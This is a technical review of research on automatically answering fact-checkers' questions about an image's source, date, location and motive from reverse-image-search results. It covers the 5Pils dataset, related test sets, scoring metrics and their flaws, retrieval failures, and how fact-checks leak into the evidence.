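# Answering fact-checkers' questions about images from retrieved web pages: methods, scores and failures

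## What the task asks and where its questions come from

Image contextualization means finding out whether a picture has appeared before, and who made it, when, where and why. Journalists and professional fact-checkers do this by hand, which can take a long time. Since 2024, researchers have tested how much of this work AI models can do when a search supplies web pages that contain the picture.

In August 2021, a photograph of people in an aircraft circulated with the claim that it showed 800 evacuees whom the Indian Air Force had flown out of Kabul. Factly, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published a correction on 17 August. The photograph was from 2013 and showed an American aircraft in Tacloban, in the Philippines. The US Air Force had put it on its website to document its own evacuation, Operation Damayan. Factly found this with a reverse image search, which takes an image instead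 of search words and returns web pages that contain the same image or part of it.

*Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) was the first paper to define this task for machines, and it uses the Kabul photograph to introduce it. A picture's original context, which the paper calls "meta-context", is its true source, date, location and purpose, as opposed to whatever a claim attaches to it. Nobody had altered the photograph and only the caption was false, so software that looks for forged pixels would have found nothing wrong. Fact-checkers call this an out-of-context image. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) cites a count by which such images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023.

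### The five questions and how people answer them

The questions behind Factly's correction are standard in newsrooms. Shaydanay Urbani set them out as five "pillars of verification" in *Verifying Online Information*, a guide from First Draft, which trained journalists to check online material. The print edition, Urbani (2020), has a chapter on each pillar. A classroom version, Youth and Media's *The Verification Steps*, has nearly the same list, with "timeline" in place of "provenance", and credits courses that Claire Wardle taught at First Draft. So the list looks more like a training programme's settled practice than one author's theory. Tonglet and colleagues call it the 5 Pillars.

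The first check is provenance, meaning whether the picture is the original, and Urbani considers it the most important. If the picture is a copy, the name, date and place attached to it may all belong to the copy, which would make the rest of the verification wrong. Fact-checkers rely on reverse image search for this check, and they use several engines because each has its own strengths. When Urbani wrote, Google listed the pages that included a matching image but could not sort them by date. Yandex could also find faces and mirrored pictures. TinEye sorted by date but had a smaller database. If someone presents a picture as new, finding an older copy is a strong sign of a problem.

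The source is the person who captured the picture, who may not be the person who posted it. In Urbani's example, an eyewitness in Cairo films something and sends it to a friend in Paris, who posts it, and the source is the eyewitness. To find the source, a checker reads the uploader's other posts, looks for the same username on other sites, and tries to speak to the person directly.

The timestamp on a post gives only the time of upload. Cameras store the time of capture in the image file, in hidden data called Exif, but almost all social media platforms strip this out, so the checker has to ask the uploader for the original file. If the original isn't available, the angle of the sun and old weather records can help narrow down the date. Geotags are easy to get wrong or fake, so to find the location the checker looks for road signs, telephone numbers, licence plates, hills or an oddly shaped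 roof, and compares them with satellite and street-level imagery. This comparison can still mislead, since a war or a hurricane may have changed the area after the satellite image was taken.

The chapter on motivation is the shortest because Urbani thinks it "nearly impossible to verify" why someone captured and shared something. At best, a checker can ask, and the answer may not be true. The motive still matters. One picture in the collection of Tonglet and colleagues purported to show the discovery of giant human skeletons. An artist had made it for a digital art competition, and knowing this makes clear that the artist didn't intend a hoax.

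A second altered picture shows why provenance matters. In it, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support Argentina's team. A reverse image search found the unaltered version, in which the television behind him showed something else. That version led back to Ronaldo's own account and a message of support for Portugal.

When reverse image search finds nothing, people fall back on what they know. Tonglet and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a military convoy in dry country with mountains behind it. Someone who knows the region might guess that it was taken in the Horn of Africa, and then that it shows the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, the main recent conflict in the region. A web search based on that guess, "soldiers convoy war ethiopia tigray truck", confirms it. The tenth result is the same picture on the photo agency Getty's site, with a caption that answers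 all the questions.

Tonglet and colleagues searched the fact-checking articles in their collection for the names of techniques, and found that 86% mention reverse image search, while about 2% each mention geolocation and keyword search. The two small figures are probably too low, since a writer can use a satellite map without naming the method. Even so, reverse image search is clearly the most common technique, and it is natural that the first automated systems rely on it.

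### Why fact-checkers want context more than a score

Before 2024, most research on visual misinformation aimed to produce a veracity score, a number or label for how likely it is that an image is forged or that its caption does not fit it. Professional fact-checkers were unenthusiastic about this kind of output. The main evidence is *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), for which the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact interviewed people at nineteen organisations, including Factly and East Africa's PesaCheck. Many interviewees thought that "automated fact checking" meant giving machines jobs that need human judgement, such as weighing how credible a piece of evidence is or recognising satire. The only point they all agreed on was that machines would not replace them any time soon.

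Tonglet and colleagues conclude from this and related work that fact-checkers distrust automated scores, since a wrong one could end up in print, but do want tools that supply evidence and context. The interviews support the first conclusion better than the second. Interviewees found it hardest to imagine automating research, the tracking down of sources and framing, which in Full Fact's summary they saw as a "distant and unrealistic fantasy". Image contextualization aims to do more or less that. But the Turkish organisation Teyit said it could use a tool that detected photos and videos, and Dubawa in Nigeria wanted anything that shortened the time between seeing a claim and publishing a check. Fact-checkers seem to want a tool that gathers information and leaves the judgement to a person. The interviews took place in early 2020, before any of the models that researchers have since tried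 on this task existed, so opinions may have changed.

The better argument for context is that fact-checkers use it. Tonglet and colleagues list four uses, and a score could serve at most the first. First, the true date and place show that a picture doesn't match the claim, as with the Kabul photograph. Second, context lets a correction tell readers what is true as well as what is false, which it must do to be convincing. Third, a newsroom that knows a picture's history can warn people before a false story about it spreads. Fourth, context helps an editor decide whether a picture deserves attention, because an unreliable source or a scene of war makes it more urgent.

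In the *COVE* paper, Tonglet and colleagues gave six students 30 news photographs, each with an old caption known to be false, and asked them to judge three new captions for each photograph. They then split the students into two groups of three and let them try again with help. One group saw the original context predicted by COVE, the paper's system, and the other saw explanations from SNIFFER, an earlier system that points out inconsistencies between an image and its caption.

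- With the predicted context, accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6%.
- With the explanations, it rose from 38.9% to 60.0%.

The low starting figures mean that knowing the old caption was false helped little in judging a new one. An explanation of why a caption is false covers only the details it gets wrong, while a photograph's date or place applies to every later caption too. The direction of the gap is what one would expect, but its size deserves some caution because only six students took part and the photographs came from cases where COVE had already caught the old caption.

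### The task in formal terms

Automated systems for this work combine a few standard parts. A text model is a language model that reads only text, so it can get information about an image only from words. A vision-language model also takes the image itself as input. A retriever is a program that fetches outside material for a model to read, a step called retrieval. In the basic system, the retriever is a reverse image search engine, and the pages it returns are the evidence.

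Tonglet and colleagues write the task like this:

A = argmaxₐ P(a | Q, I, E), where E = R(W)

Q is one of the context questions, I is the image, W is the open web, R is the retriever, and E is the set of evidence items that R finds on W. The system should return the answer a that is most probable given the question, the image and the evidence. In practice, no model compares all possible answers. It writes one out piece by piece, with randomness set low.

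The formula does not include the claim. In the Kabul case, the system would get the photograph, the pages and a question such as "Where was the image taken?", but not the claim about Kabul unless one of the pages repeated it. This keeps the answer from depending on any particular caption, but it leaves out information that a human checker always has. The later *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) gives the model the claim along with the image and the evidence.

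The rules bar the retriever from using the fact-checkers' own articles and anything newer than the fact-check in question. The quality of the retrieved evidence E limits every later step, especially identifying the image's source, which a model can rarely do from the image alone.

The system does not pass the provenance question to a model. It records "yes" if the retriever finds a full or partial match, and "no" or "unknown" otherwise. "No" and "unknown" are hard to tell apart in practice, because a failed search looks the same whether the picture is new or the engine missed it. Provenance results therefore measure the search engine. The model answers the other four questions, giving free text for source and motivation, a timestamp for date, and a place name for location that maps to coordinates where possible. Each kind of answer needs its own scoring method.

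### Building 5Pils

Testing systems on this task requires pictures whose original context someone has already established. Tonglet and colleagues looked for fact-checking organisations that publish at least some articles in English, show the picture in the article, do not routinely stamp "Fake" across it, and are verified signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members commit to common standards. Three organisations met these criteria: Factly, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan. The team collected the web addresses of these organisations' articles from 2019 to 2023 from the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, and kept the addresses that contained "photo", "image" or "picture". This gave 3,424 articles, of which 1,692 remained after the team removed duplicates, articles in other languages, articles that did not check an image and articles with markings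 over the picture.

The team assumed that each article discusses at least some of the five questions, so they used GPT-4 to extract the answers from the articles. They prompted it for a structured record with the claimed and the real value of each item in separate fields, to keep it from confusing the false story with the true one. For the Kabul photograph, the record gives "Kabul, Afghanistan" as the claimed location and "Tacloban city, Philippines" as the real one, with 2021 and 2013 as the respective dates. It also gives one motive for the person who made the claim and another for the US Air Force. Where an article gave no answer, the model had to write that there was not enough information. Sixteen articles yielded no answers, which left the 1,676 images of the finished dataset, 5Pils. Each question has an answer for at least 68% of the images, and 87% of the images have answers to three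 or more questions.

Three students then read the articles for 50 randomly chosen images and marked each extracted answer as correct, missing or incorrect.

| Question | Correct by majority vote | Correct by unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 100% | 94% |
| Source | 100% | 82% |
| Date | 98% | 90% |
| Location | 96% | 82% |
| Motivation | 94% | 76% |

The 94% means that a majority objected to three of the 50 answers. Every fault that a majority found was an omission. Omissions do less harm than errors, because a missing answer only removes a question from the test, while a wrong one lowers the scores of good systems. The unanimous figures are lower. For motivation, at least one student objected to 12 of the 50 answers, though again mostly because something was missing.

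The majority figures are probably nearer the truth. Geng and colleagues later used the same method on a larger scale, with the newer GPT-4o, and their paid annotators also disagreed a good deal. When Geng and colleagues checked the whole test set by hand, they found only 0.7% of the labels wholly or partly wrong, and concluded that the annotators had seen errors that were not there.

Neither check can detect weaknesses in the articles themselves. In one case GPT-4, here being tested, correctly named the photographer, but the answer scored zero because the article had mentioned only the website that hosted the picture. The problem is worse for motivation, because the label records a fact-checker's view of something that, according to Urbani, can hardly be verified. The authors did not ask fact-checkers to take the test. They assume that people would score close to 100%, because the labels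 come from people's investigations. A fact-checker seeing these pictures for the first time, with only an hour and one search engine, might do much worse.

The team divided the images by time into a training set (60%), a validation set for tuning (10%) and a test set (30%). The training images come from articles up to 31 May 2022, the validation images run to 20 September 2022, and the test images to 28 December 2023. A random split could have put articles about the same event in both the training and test sets. The split by time doesn't help if a model was itself trained on the test articles, and the newest articles in 5Pils are now almost three years old. Geng and colleagues raise this risk for their own dataset and report no such leak in the five models they tested. Results on 5Pils from models of 2025 or 2026 need the same check.

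Social media users were the first to publish at least 13% of the pictures, and news agencies more than 10%, so even pictures from agencies such as Reuters are misused. Most pictures are only a few years older than the claim about them. Those used in claims about the war in Tigray were taken around the world, including in the United States, whose drones and training flights are presented as scenes from the war. East Africa and South Asia supply the most pictures, and 5Pils has many more from sub-Saharan Africa than earlier misinformation datasets did. Few come from Latin America and Oceania, because the team used only articles in English. Nearly all the pictures have been used in false claims, because fact-checkers seldom write about true ones.

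### The other test sets

Much of the later work uses four other collections, including 5Pils-OOC and M4FC. *COVE* introduced 5Pils-OOC, a subset of 5Pils for judging captions. Each image has the false caption that fact-checkers addressed and an accurate one that GPT-4 wrote from the original context. The questions also cover the people, things and event in the picture. M4FC, by Geng and colleagues, draws on 22 organisations in 17 countries and adds other tasks, such as spotting fake images and checking a location against a map.

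TARA is older than 5Pils and unrelated to fact-checking. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of pictures from *New York Times* articles, none later than 2021. According to *GETReason* (2025), its dates and places were extracted automatically from the articles, and they describe what the article is about, so an archive photograph in a current story could carry the wrong date. According to *PuzzleGPT* (2025), the labels are open-ended and each picture has its own, so a system cannot pick from a short list. Reverse image search would return the article that each picture came from, so TARA is useful mainly for methods that don't use such a search. In AVerImaTeC, a system must give a verdict on a claim that combines text and images, and it writes its own questions along the way.

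| Test set | Size | Language of the claims or captions | What the system has to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5Pils-OOC | 624 images, 1,248 captions | English | Seven items of original context; whether the caption is accurate |
| M4FC | 4,982 images, 6,980 claims | Ten, including Arabic, Tamil and Turkish | Eight items of original context, as one of six tasks |
| TARA | 15,429 images | English | Date and location |
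| AVerImaTeC | 1,297 claims | English | A verdict on the claim, with evidence |

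## How answers are scored

Tonglet and colleagues score each of the five questions separately. Every score runs from 0 to 1, though papers usually print it as a percentage. Most scores are computed by comparing the system's answer with a reference answer from the fact-check. The ranking of retrieved pages is scored separately, using nDCG. AVerImaTeC counts a verdict only if the evidence behind it is good enough.

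The Kabul photograph makes a convenient worked example, because UKP Lab's *Image, Tell me your story!* repository (2024), where the authors' research group shares the data, shows its full record. Against the false claim of Kabul in 2021, the reference answers are:

- source: "US Airforce's official website"
- date: "2013"
- location: "Tacloban city, Philippines"
- motivation: "To document the US Airforce's operation Damayan evacuation in 2013"

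### Provenance

The provenance score measures recall. It is the share of images that had appeared before, according to the fact-check, for which the search returned a page with a full or partial match. If there are 400 such images and the search finds matching pages for 300 of them, the score is 75%.

The score leaves out images whose reference answer is "no" or "unknown", so false alarms don't lower it. A search engine that returned some loosely similar picture every time would score 100%. This matters little as long as everyone uses the same engine, but it makes the score a poor way to compare a strict engine with a lax one. The content of the pages doesn't affect the score either, so a page with no caption counts as much as the Getty page that answers every question.

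### Source and motivation

For free text, the standard tools measure how many words the answer shares with the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then divides twice the length of that series by the total number of words in the two texts.

Suppose a system answers "US Air Force" to the question about the Kabul photograph's source. The reference spells "Airforce's" as one word, so the answer shares only "US" with it and scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 4) = 0.29. The false answer "Indian Air Force's official website" shares "official website" with the reference and scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 4) = 0.44. The exact scores depend on how the software splits words, but the false answer scores higher either way.

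METEOR is a little more forgiving, since it also matches words with the same stem and, in most versions, synonyms. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the answer covers), gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered. For example, all three words of the answer "Documenting the evacuation" to the motivation question match, because "documenting" and "document" share a stem, but they cover only three of the reference's ten words. The original version of METEOR gives this answer about 0.27, though a fact-checker would probably accept it as a short answer. So the best METEOR score that Tonglet and colleagues report for motivation, 17%, doesn't mean that 17% of the answers were right. The score is useful for comparing systems but gives little indication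 of how many answers a person would accept.

BERTScore is designed to credit similar meanings even when the wording differs. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "To record the relief flights" would get credit for "record" if the other text said "document", whereas ROUGE-L would give no credit for that match.

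BERTScore has been the least informative of the three. In the 2024 study, the vision-language model LLaVA, working from the image alone, got a BERTScore of 68.5% for motivation and a METEOR of 3.3%. GPT-4, working from the retrieved text, got 51.0% and 12.6%. The two metrics also disagree in the *COVE* paper. On 5Pils-OOC, COVE scored higher than the earlier baseline on METEOR (15.1% against 3.0%) but lower on BERTScore (56.1% against 62.0%). A likely reason is that most answers to "why was the image taken?" sound alike, so BERTScore rates any sentence about reporting on an event as close to any other. The paper uses METEOR in its main results and leaves BERTScore to an appendix, which seems the right choice.

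COVE scores its extra questions with the same metrics. It uses METEOR for the things and the event in a picture, and F1, which balances precision and recall, for the names of people. If the reference has two people and the system names one of them and nobody else, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. For *M4FC*, Geng and colleagues kept these metrics for context questions. A language model judge could in principle mark "US Air Force" as correct, but they used one only for two other tasks, extracting claims and predicting the claimant's intent.

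### Dates

Exact match gives 1 if the predicted date matches the reference date and 0 otherwise. The best rate in the 2024 study was 7.6%, which rose to 13.9% when only the month and year had to match and to 19.8% when only the year did.

Because a near miss is still useful to a fact-checker, Tonglet and colleagues added Δ, which shrinks as the error grows:

Δ = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the distance in years between a predicted date and the reference date, and N is the number of reference dates. For the Kabul photograph, 2013 scores 1, 2012 or 2014 scores 1/2, and the claim's date of 2021 scores 1/9 (0.11). The score changes much more near the correct date than far from it, so correcting a one-year error adds 0.5, while reducing an eight-year error to seven adds about 0.01.

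N, the number of reference dates, is usually 1. If the picture is a collage of photographs from 2013 and 2020, an algorithm pairs the predicted dates with the reference dates to minimize the distances between them. An answer of "2020" then scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Because the formula divides by the number of reference dates, not the number of guesses, extra guesses don't lower the score. Under the formula as printed, a model could list every year from 2010 to 2023 and score close to 1. The prompt allows this by asking for "one or more dates".

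The best Δ in the 2024 study was 39.4%, for LLaVA with both the image and the text. The paper describes this as an average distance of a year and a half, because 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.40. That is a loose reading. Several quite different sets of answers give about the same score:

| Answers | Δ | Average error of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.5 years off | 0.40 | 1.5 years |
| 40% exact, 60% abstentions | 0.40 | None |
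| 35% exact, 65% ten years off | 0.41 | 6.5 years |

LLaVA's exact-match rate was only about 5%, so its answers can't have looked like the last two rows. But a few very large errors barely lower Δ, so for a model that nearly always answers, we can conclude only that the average error was at least about a year and a half, and it may have been much larger.

Research on text questions with numbers and dates as answers has run into the same gap between being exactly right and being close. Abbood and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, found that some models with low exact-match rates still made small errors, and that the commonest error was to miss by one. They propose a measure called MASE, which divides each error by the distance between the true answer and the average answer in the dataset:

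MASE = (1/n) Σ |predicted − true| / |true − average|

If the average date in a collection were 2020, answering 2021 when the correct date is 2013 would score 8/7, or about 1.14. Lower is better, and a system that always answers with the average date scores exactly 1, so a score above 1 is worse than that baseline. None of the scores for image dates has a built-in baseline like this.

### Locations

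Tonglet and colleagues score place names as text, with ROUGE-L and METEOR. When GeoNames, a public database of places, has coordinates for the reference, they also use two measures of how far off the answer is.

COΔ uses the same formula as Δ, with d as the distance in thousands of kilometres. Kabul is about 6,200 km from Tacloban, so the claim's location scores 1 / (1 + 6.2) = 0.14. An answer 1,000 km off scores 0.5. Since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, any place name that maps to coordinates gets at least 0.05.

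HLΔ counts the steps between two places in GeoNames' hierarchy. The United States and Chicago are two steps apart because Illinois comes between them, so answering "USA" for a photograph of Chicago scores 1/3. If Kabul and Tacloban are also two steps below their countries, the path between them through Asia has six steps, and mistaking one for the other scores 1/7.

The two measures agree about Kabul, but they can differ. Kinshasa and Brazzaville are in different countries, facing each other across the Congo River. Mistaking one for the other would barely lower the COΔ score but would score about 1/7 on HLΔ. COΔ also treats vague answers unevenly, since a country's coordinates are a single point near its middle. "Philippines" for Tacloban and "USA" for Chicago are both correct and equally vague, but the first is about 400 km off and scores 0.71, while the second is more than 900 km off and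 scores about 0.5.

The paper describes its best location scores as average errors, with 49.5% on COΔ corresponding to a thousand kilometres and 40.3% on HLΔ to a step and a half. These conversions need the same caution as the figure of a year and a half for dates.

### GREAT

*GETReason* introduced another score for dates and locations, which later work on TARA has taken up. Its name, GREAT, stands for "Geospatial, Reasoning and Event Accuracy with Temporal alignment". The location part falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 1,000 km:

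location score = max(0, 1 − distance / 1,000 km)

| Distance from the true place | COΔ | GREAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 500 km | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 km | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6,200 km (Kabul for Tacloban) | 0.14 | 0 |

GREAT is the stricter of the two at every distance. An answer in the wrong part of the world scores zero, which suits fact-checkers, but its scores don't distinguish a system that picks the right continent from one that picks at random.

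The location scores in *NewsRECON*, by Tonglet and colleagues, conflict with these formulas. The paper gives its best model a GREAT score of 57.6% and a COΔ of 38.4%. If both scores cover the same answers, COΔ should be at least as high as GREAT, because 1 / (1 + d) is never smaller than 1 − d. COΔ also stays within three points of the exact-match rate for every model in the paper's main results, as would happen if the software had measured distance in kilometres instead of thousands of kilometres. Whatever the cause, it is safer not to compare these COΔ figures with those for 5Pils.

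The date part of GREAT splits a date into five pieces. The century has to match exactly. Each other piece scores 1 minus the ratio of its error to a tolerance, with a minimum of zero. The total is a weighted average of the five scores.

| Piece of the date | Tolerance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Century | None | 1 |
| Decade | 50 | 1 |
| Year | 5 | 1.25 |
| Month | 6 | 1.5 |
| Day | 15 | 1.5 |

The reference for the Kabul photograph is only a year, so the version that Tonglet and colleagues use for *NewsRECON* leaves out the month and day. If the decades count as 2010 and 2020, an answer of 2021 when the correct year is 2013 scores 1 for the century, 0.8 for the decade and 0 for the year. The weighted average is 1.8 / 3.25 = 0.55, five times the answer's score on Δ.

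Scoring the year, month and day on separate scales can also give a closer date a lower score. If a photograph dates from 31 December 2019, the answer "1 January 2020" is one day off but scores only 0.45, because it has the wrong month and day. The answer "31 December 2013" is six years off and scores 0.80.

A model can have a GREAT date score near 60% and get almost no dates exactly right. On TARA, Tonglet and colleagues tested five open vision-language models, with and without retrieved news articles. The models got between 0.8% and 4.8% of the dates exactly right, but their GREAT date scores ran from 51.0% to 61.3%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When the team replaced NewsRECON's predicted dates with the nearest date that occurs in the test set, exact matches rose from 3.2% to 12.4%, but the GREAT date score fell from 58.8% to 58.2%.

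A model needs little skill to score 60%. TARA's pictures date from 2010 to 2021. If their true dates were spread evenly across those years, and each had a day and a month, answering "15 June 2015" every time would score about 0.64, more than any of the models. Even with no credit for the year, the other four pieces would bring the score to about 0.55. The real dates won't be spread perfectly evenly, so the actual score may differ somewhat. On Δ the same guess would get about 0.32, while the best model got 0.45, so Δ is a much better measure of whether a model has learned anything about a picture's date.

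*GETReason* adds a score for the event in the picture. It compares the answer's description with the reference description by the cosine similarity of their vectors, rescaled from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. Two unrelated descriptions have a similarity of about 0, so they get 0.5. In the paper's tests on TARA, every method scored between 57% and 70% for the event. The event makes up 40% of the total on TARA, and date and location make up 30% each, so an irrelevant description adds about 20 points. *NewsRECON* leaves out the event and averages the date and location scores.

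### Abstentions and over-precise answers

When the reference answer has no place, GREAT's location part gives every system a 1 instead of dropping the question, which raises all the averages. A system that abstains gets zero or close to it, because it gives no date or place to compare and "not enough information" shares hardly any words with a real answer.

Any guess therefore scores higher than abstaining on Δ and COΔ. For example, a system that dates ten photographs, each three years off, scores a Δ of 0.25, while a system that dates two of them exactly and abstains on the rest scores 0.20. A fact-checker would surely prefer the second system, because none of its answers could lead to a published error.

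The 2024 study has a real example of this. With both image and text, GPT-4 got more dates exactly right than LLaVA, 6.3% against 5.1%, but its Δ was about half as high, 19.9% against 39.4%. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 often declining to answer, whereas LLaVA always gave an estimate. Guesses score well on 5Pils in particular because most of its pictures are recent. If the true year were equally likely to be the year of the claim or any of the three before it, always answering with the year of the claim would give a Δ of 52%. The model doesn't see the claim, but it can easily guess a recent year.

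Prompts that allow abstention therefore lower scores, even when abstaining under uncertainty is sound advice. For *NewsRECON*, Tonglet and colleagues removed the *GETReason* prompt's instruction to reply "NA" when uncertain, because models gave that reply even to questions they could answer. That change, together with a clearer request for a full date, improved the results slightly. A fairer report would separately give the share of questions a system answers and the quality of those answers. Without both figures, readers can't tell whether a low Δ comes from bad guesses or from appropriate abstention.

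Answers more precise than the reference also lose credit, as with the photographer whom GPT-4 named correctly. The numeric scores for places and dates have the same problem in a milder form. If a reference said only "Philippines", the correct answer "Tacloban" would get 0.71 on COΔ. The Kabul photograph's record stores "2013" as 14 January 2013, presumably because the software requires a day and month. If the date of Operation Damayan, which followed the November 2013 typhoon in the Philippines, were stored the same way and the software counts parts of a year, the correct answer "November 2013" would be ten months off and score about 0.55, while "January 2013" would score almost 1.

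TARA's original measure of partial correctness, Example-F1, has a related problem. It turns each answer into a set of levels and measures the overlap:

Example-F1 = 2 × (levels in common) / (levels in the reference + levels in the prediction)

Suppose the true date is 15 November 2013. The answer "2013" has one level, which is correct, and scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5 on Example-F1. The answer "10 June 2013" has the same correct year but adds two wrong levels, so it scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. A model does better by stopping at the year, and *PuzzleGPT* reports that models which predict only the year get abnormally high scores. The paper uses a corrected version of the measure for most of its experiments. Example-F1 also gives oddly high scores for places. Kabul and Tacloban share a continent, so the false location in the Kabul case scores 0.33, against 0.14 on COΔ and 0 on GREAT.

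For *NewsRECON*, Tonglet and colleagues compare dates and places only down to the level of detail in the reference. If the reference is a year, they ignore the predicted month and day. They argue that the level of detail in TARA and 5Pils-OOC is often arbitrary, and the filler date in the Kabul record supports this. Their method removes the penalty for dates and places that are more precise than the reference. But a source is free text without levels of detail to ignore, so a correct photographer's name can still score zero.

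## Finding web pages that show the image

The baseline that Tonglet and colleagues built for 5Pils looks for evidence in two steps. It first sends the image to Google's reverse image search through the Google Cloud Vision API and requests up to 50 web addresses. It then scrapes the page at each address, which means downloading the page and extracting its contents.

The team scraped the pages with Trafilatura, a free tool that tries to keep the article and drop the menus and footers around it. Trafilatura also extracts the title, a short description, the author, the name of the site and the publication date. A separate script looks for the image on the page and takes its caption if there is one. All the text from one page counts as one piece of evidence.

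The caption is probably the most valuable part of a retrieved page, since the rest may be about the news story and not the picture. Few pages supply one. For 5Pils-OOC, Tonglet and colleagues found captions so rarely that they gave COVE the page titles instead. They left out the other fields, including the publication date, to keep the comparison with older systems fair. The missing publication dates may be one reason COVE scored only 7.0% for dates on that test set.

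The search found at most 37 pages for a picture and 6.84 on average. For the test set, it found 2,284 pages, 64.1% of them in English. The average seems to cover only pictures for which Google found at least one page, because the test set has about 500 pictures and 2,284 pages would be only about 4.5 each. If the average of 6.84 holds for the test set, the pages belong to about 334 pictures, and the other third have none.

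Searching by image has the advantage of finding pages in languages other than English, which for 5Pils-OOC include Amharic, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. An English text search would have missed most of these pages. The model still has to be able to read them.

### What the search misses

The baseline's provenance score was 66.2%, so it found a readable page with a match for about two thirds of the pictures that had appeared before. The score does not separate cases where the engine found no page from cases where the scraper could not read the page.

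Figures from the AVerImaTeC shared task, a competition in which teams built systems for the same test, help to separate search failures from scraping failures. Its organisers also used Google Cloud Vision and Trafilatura. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reverse image search returned 9,717 addresses for the test claims, of which 7,814 (80%) yielded text. If the scraper fails on one page in five, a picture with several pages will seldom lose all of them, so the search engine probably accounts for most of the missing third. Pictures that exist only on social media are an exception, because the scraper fails on all their pages for the same reason.

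Social media sites usually block scrapers or show them a login page, but a human fact-checker can open a post in a browser. Tonglet and colleagues consider this an important difference between their baseline and a person. It matters most for the source question, because when a social media user was the first to publish a picture, the original post may be the only page that names the source.

Paywalls cause a similar problem on news sites. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) identifies them as the main reason its system often could not trace a search result back to a page with text. Its reverse image searches returned results for only about 70% of news photographs, even though news outlets had published all of them. For pictures from social media posts, the searches rarely returned anything beyond automatic guesses at what the picture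 showed. The 70% is close to the baseline's 66.2%, so a single search with Google's service may normally fail for about a third of images.

The failures also follow a pattern. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a system that searches with Google Lens, another of Google's image search tools. Lens often returned nothing for claims from the more distant past, such as 2022, or for pictures with explicit graphic content. Both are problems for fact-checkers, who often deal with pictures of war and violence. Because of these failures, someone who repeated the 5Pils searches today might also get different pages. Tonglet and colleagues published the addresses of the pages they found and a script for collecting the text, so later researchers can at least start from the same list.

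An empty search result is weak evidence that a picture is new. In *EviScene* (2026), a model chooses its own search tools. When a search finds no match, the model's instructions allow it to record only that this particular search found none. It must also treat any results as unverified candidates until it has checked them, because a page with a similar title or scene may show a different picture. The 5Pils baseline uses Google's matches without checking them.

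### Keeping the answer out of the evidence

A reverse image search on a picture that fact-checkers have already investigated will often return the fact-check itself, which makes the test far too easy. For *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp* (2020), researchers collected pictures from WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India and ran each through Google's reverse image search. If any result came from a known fact-checking site, a program copied the site's label, true or fake, without analyzing the picture. A system could answer the 5Pils questions in much the same way, because the reference answers come from fact-checking articles.

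Searching for existing fact-checks is a good way to work in a newsroom. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) compares each picture with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have debunked, and warns the user if it finds a match. But researchers mostly want to know how a system would do on a picture that nobody has checked yet, and a test that allowed fact-checks would instead measure how well the system finds other people's answers.

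The two rules for 5Pils exclude fact-checking articles and anything newer than the fact-check. The date rule is necessary because other sites repeat a correction once it is out, and a list of fact-checking organisations would not include those sites. Geng and colleagues and the AVerImaTeC organisers are stricter and exclude pages newer than the claim. This removes corrections that other people published before the fact-checkers did, along with many copies of the false story. It also removes some pages that a real fact-checker could have read, since fact-checkers start work only after the claim appears.

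Geng and colleagues compared existing datasets on this point. Among those that supply evidence, they classed MR2 and VERITE as leaking the answer, and 5Pils and AVerImaTeC as free of leaks. That seems a little generous, because it reflects the rules for excluding leaks more than the evidence that was actually collected. Tonglet and colleagues admit that their filter could not catch everything. Their paper prints four examples of GPT-4's answers with the supporting evidence, and one includes a fact-check that the filter missed.

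AVerImaTeC has a clearer case. Its organisers excluded fact-checking sites from the pages they supplied to the teams. The winning team's paper, *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), illustrates each step of its system with a claim from January 2024 that a photograph shows a 101-year-old woman who has just given birth to her 17th child. The evidence in the example includes articles from Snopes, Africa Check and the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado, which explain that the woman is holding her great-granddaughter. The model's analysis repeats this and credits the fact-checkers by name.

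The date rule could not have caught the Snopes article. A satirical website published the story in January 2016, and fact-checkers had debunked it years before someone posted it again in 2024. Old hoaxes often return, so the date rule protects a test only against corrections published after the latest reappearance. The other rule should have caught the article, since any list of fact-checking sites would include Snopes, and it isn't clear why it failed. A single example can't show how common such leaks are, but it is a reason to treat scores on these test sets as somewhat inflated. Neither rule helps if a model remembers the fact-check from its training.

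### Better scraping and a second engine

Jung and colleagues found that a large share of the pages supplied by the AVerImaTeC organisers consisted of an address without any text. Others contained only menus, cookie notices or login pages. The team wrote a program that revisits a page if its text is missing, too short, or made up mostly of stock phrases. For simple sites, the program sends an ordinary request for the page. For sites that build their pages with scripts, such as Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube and web archives, it uses Playwright, a tool that controls a real browser, to load the whole page and then copies the text.

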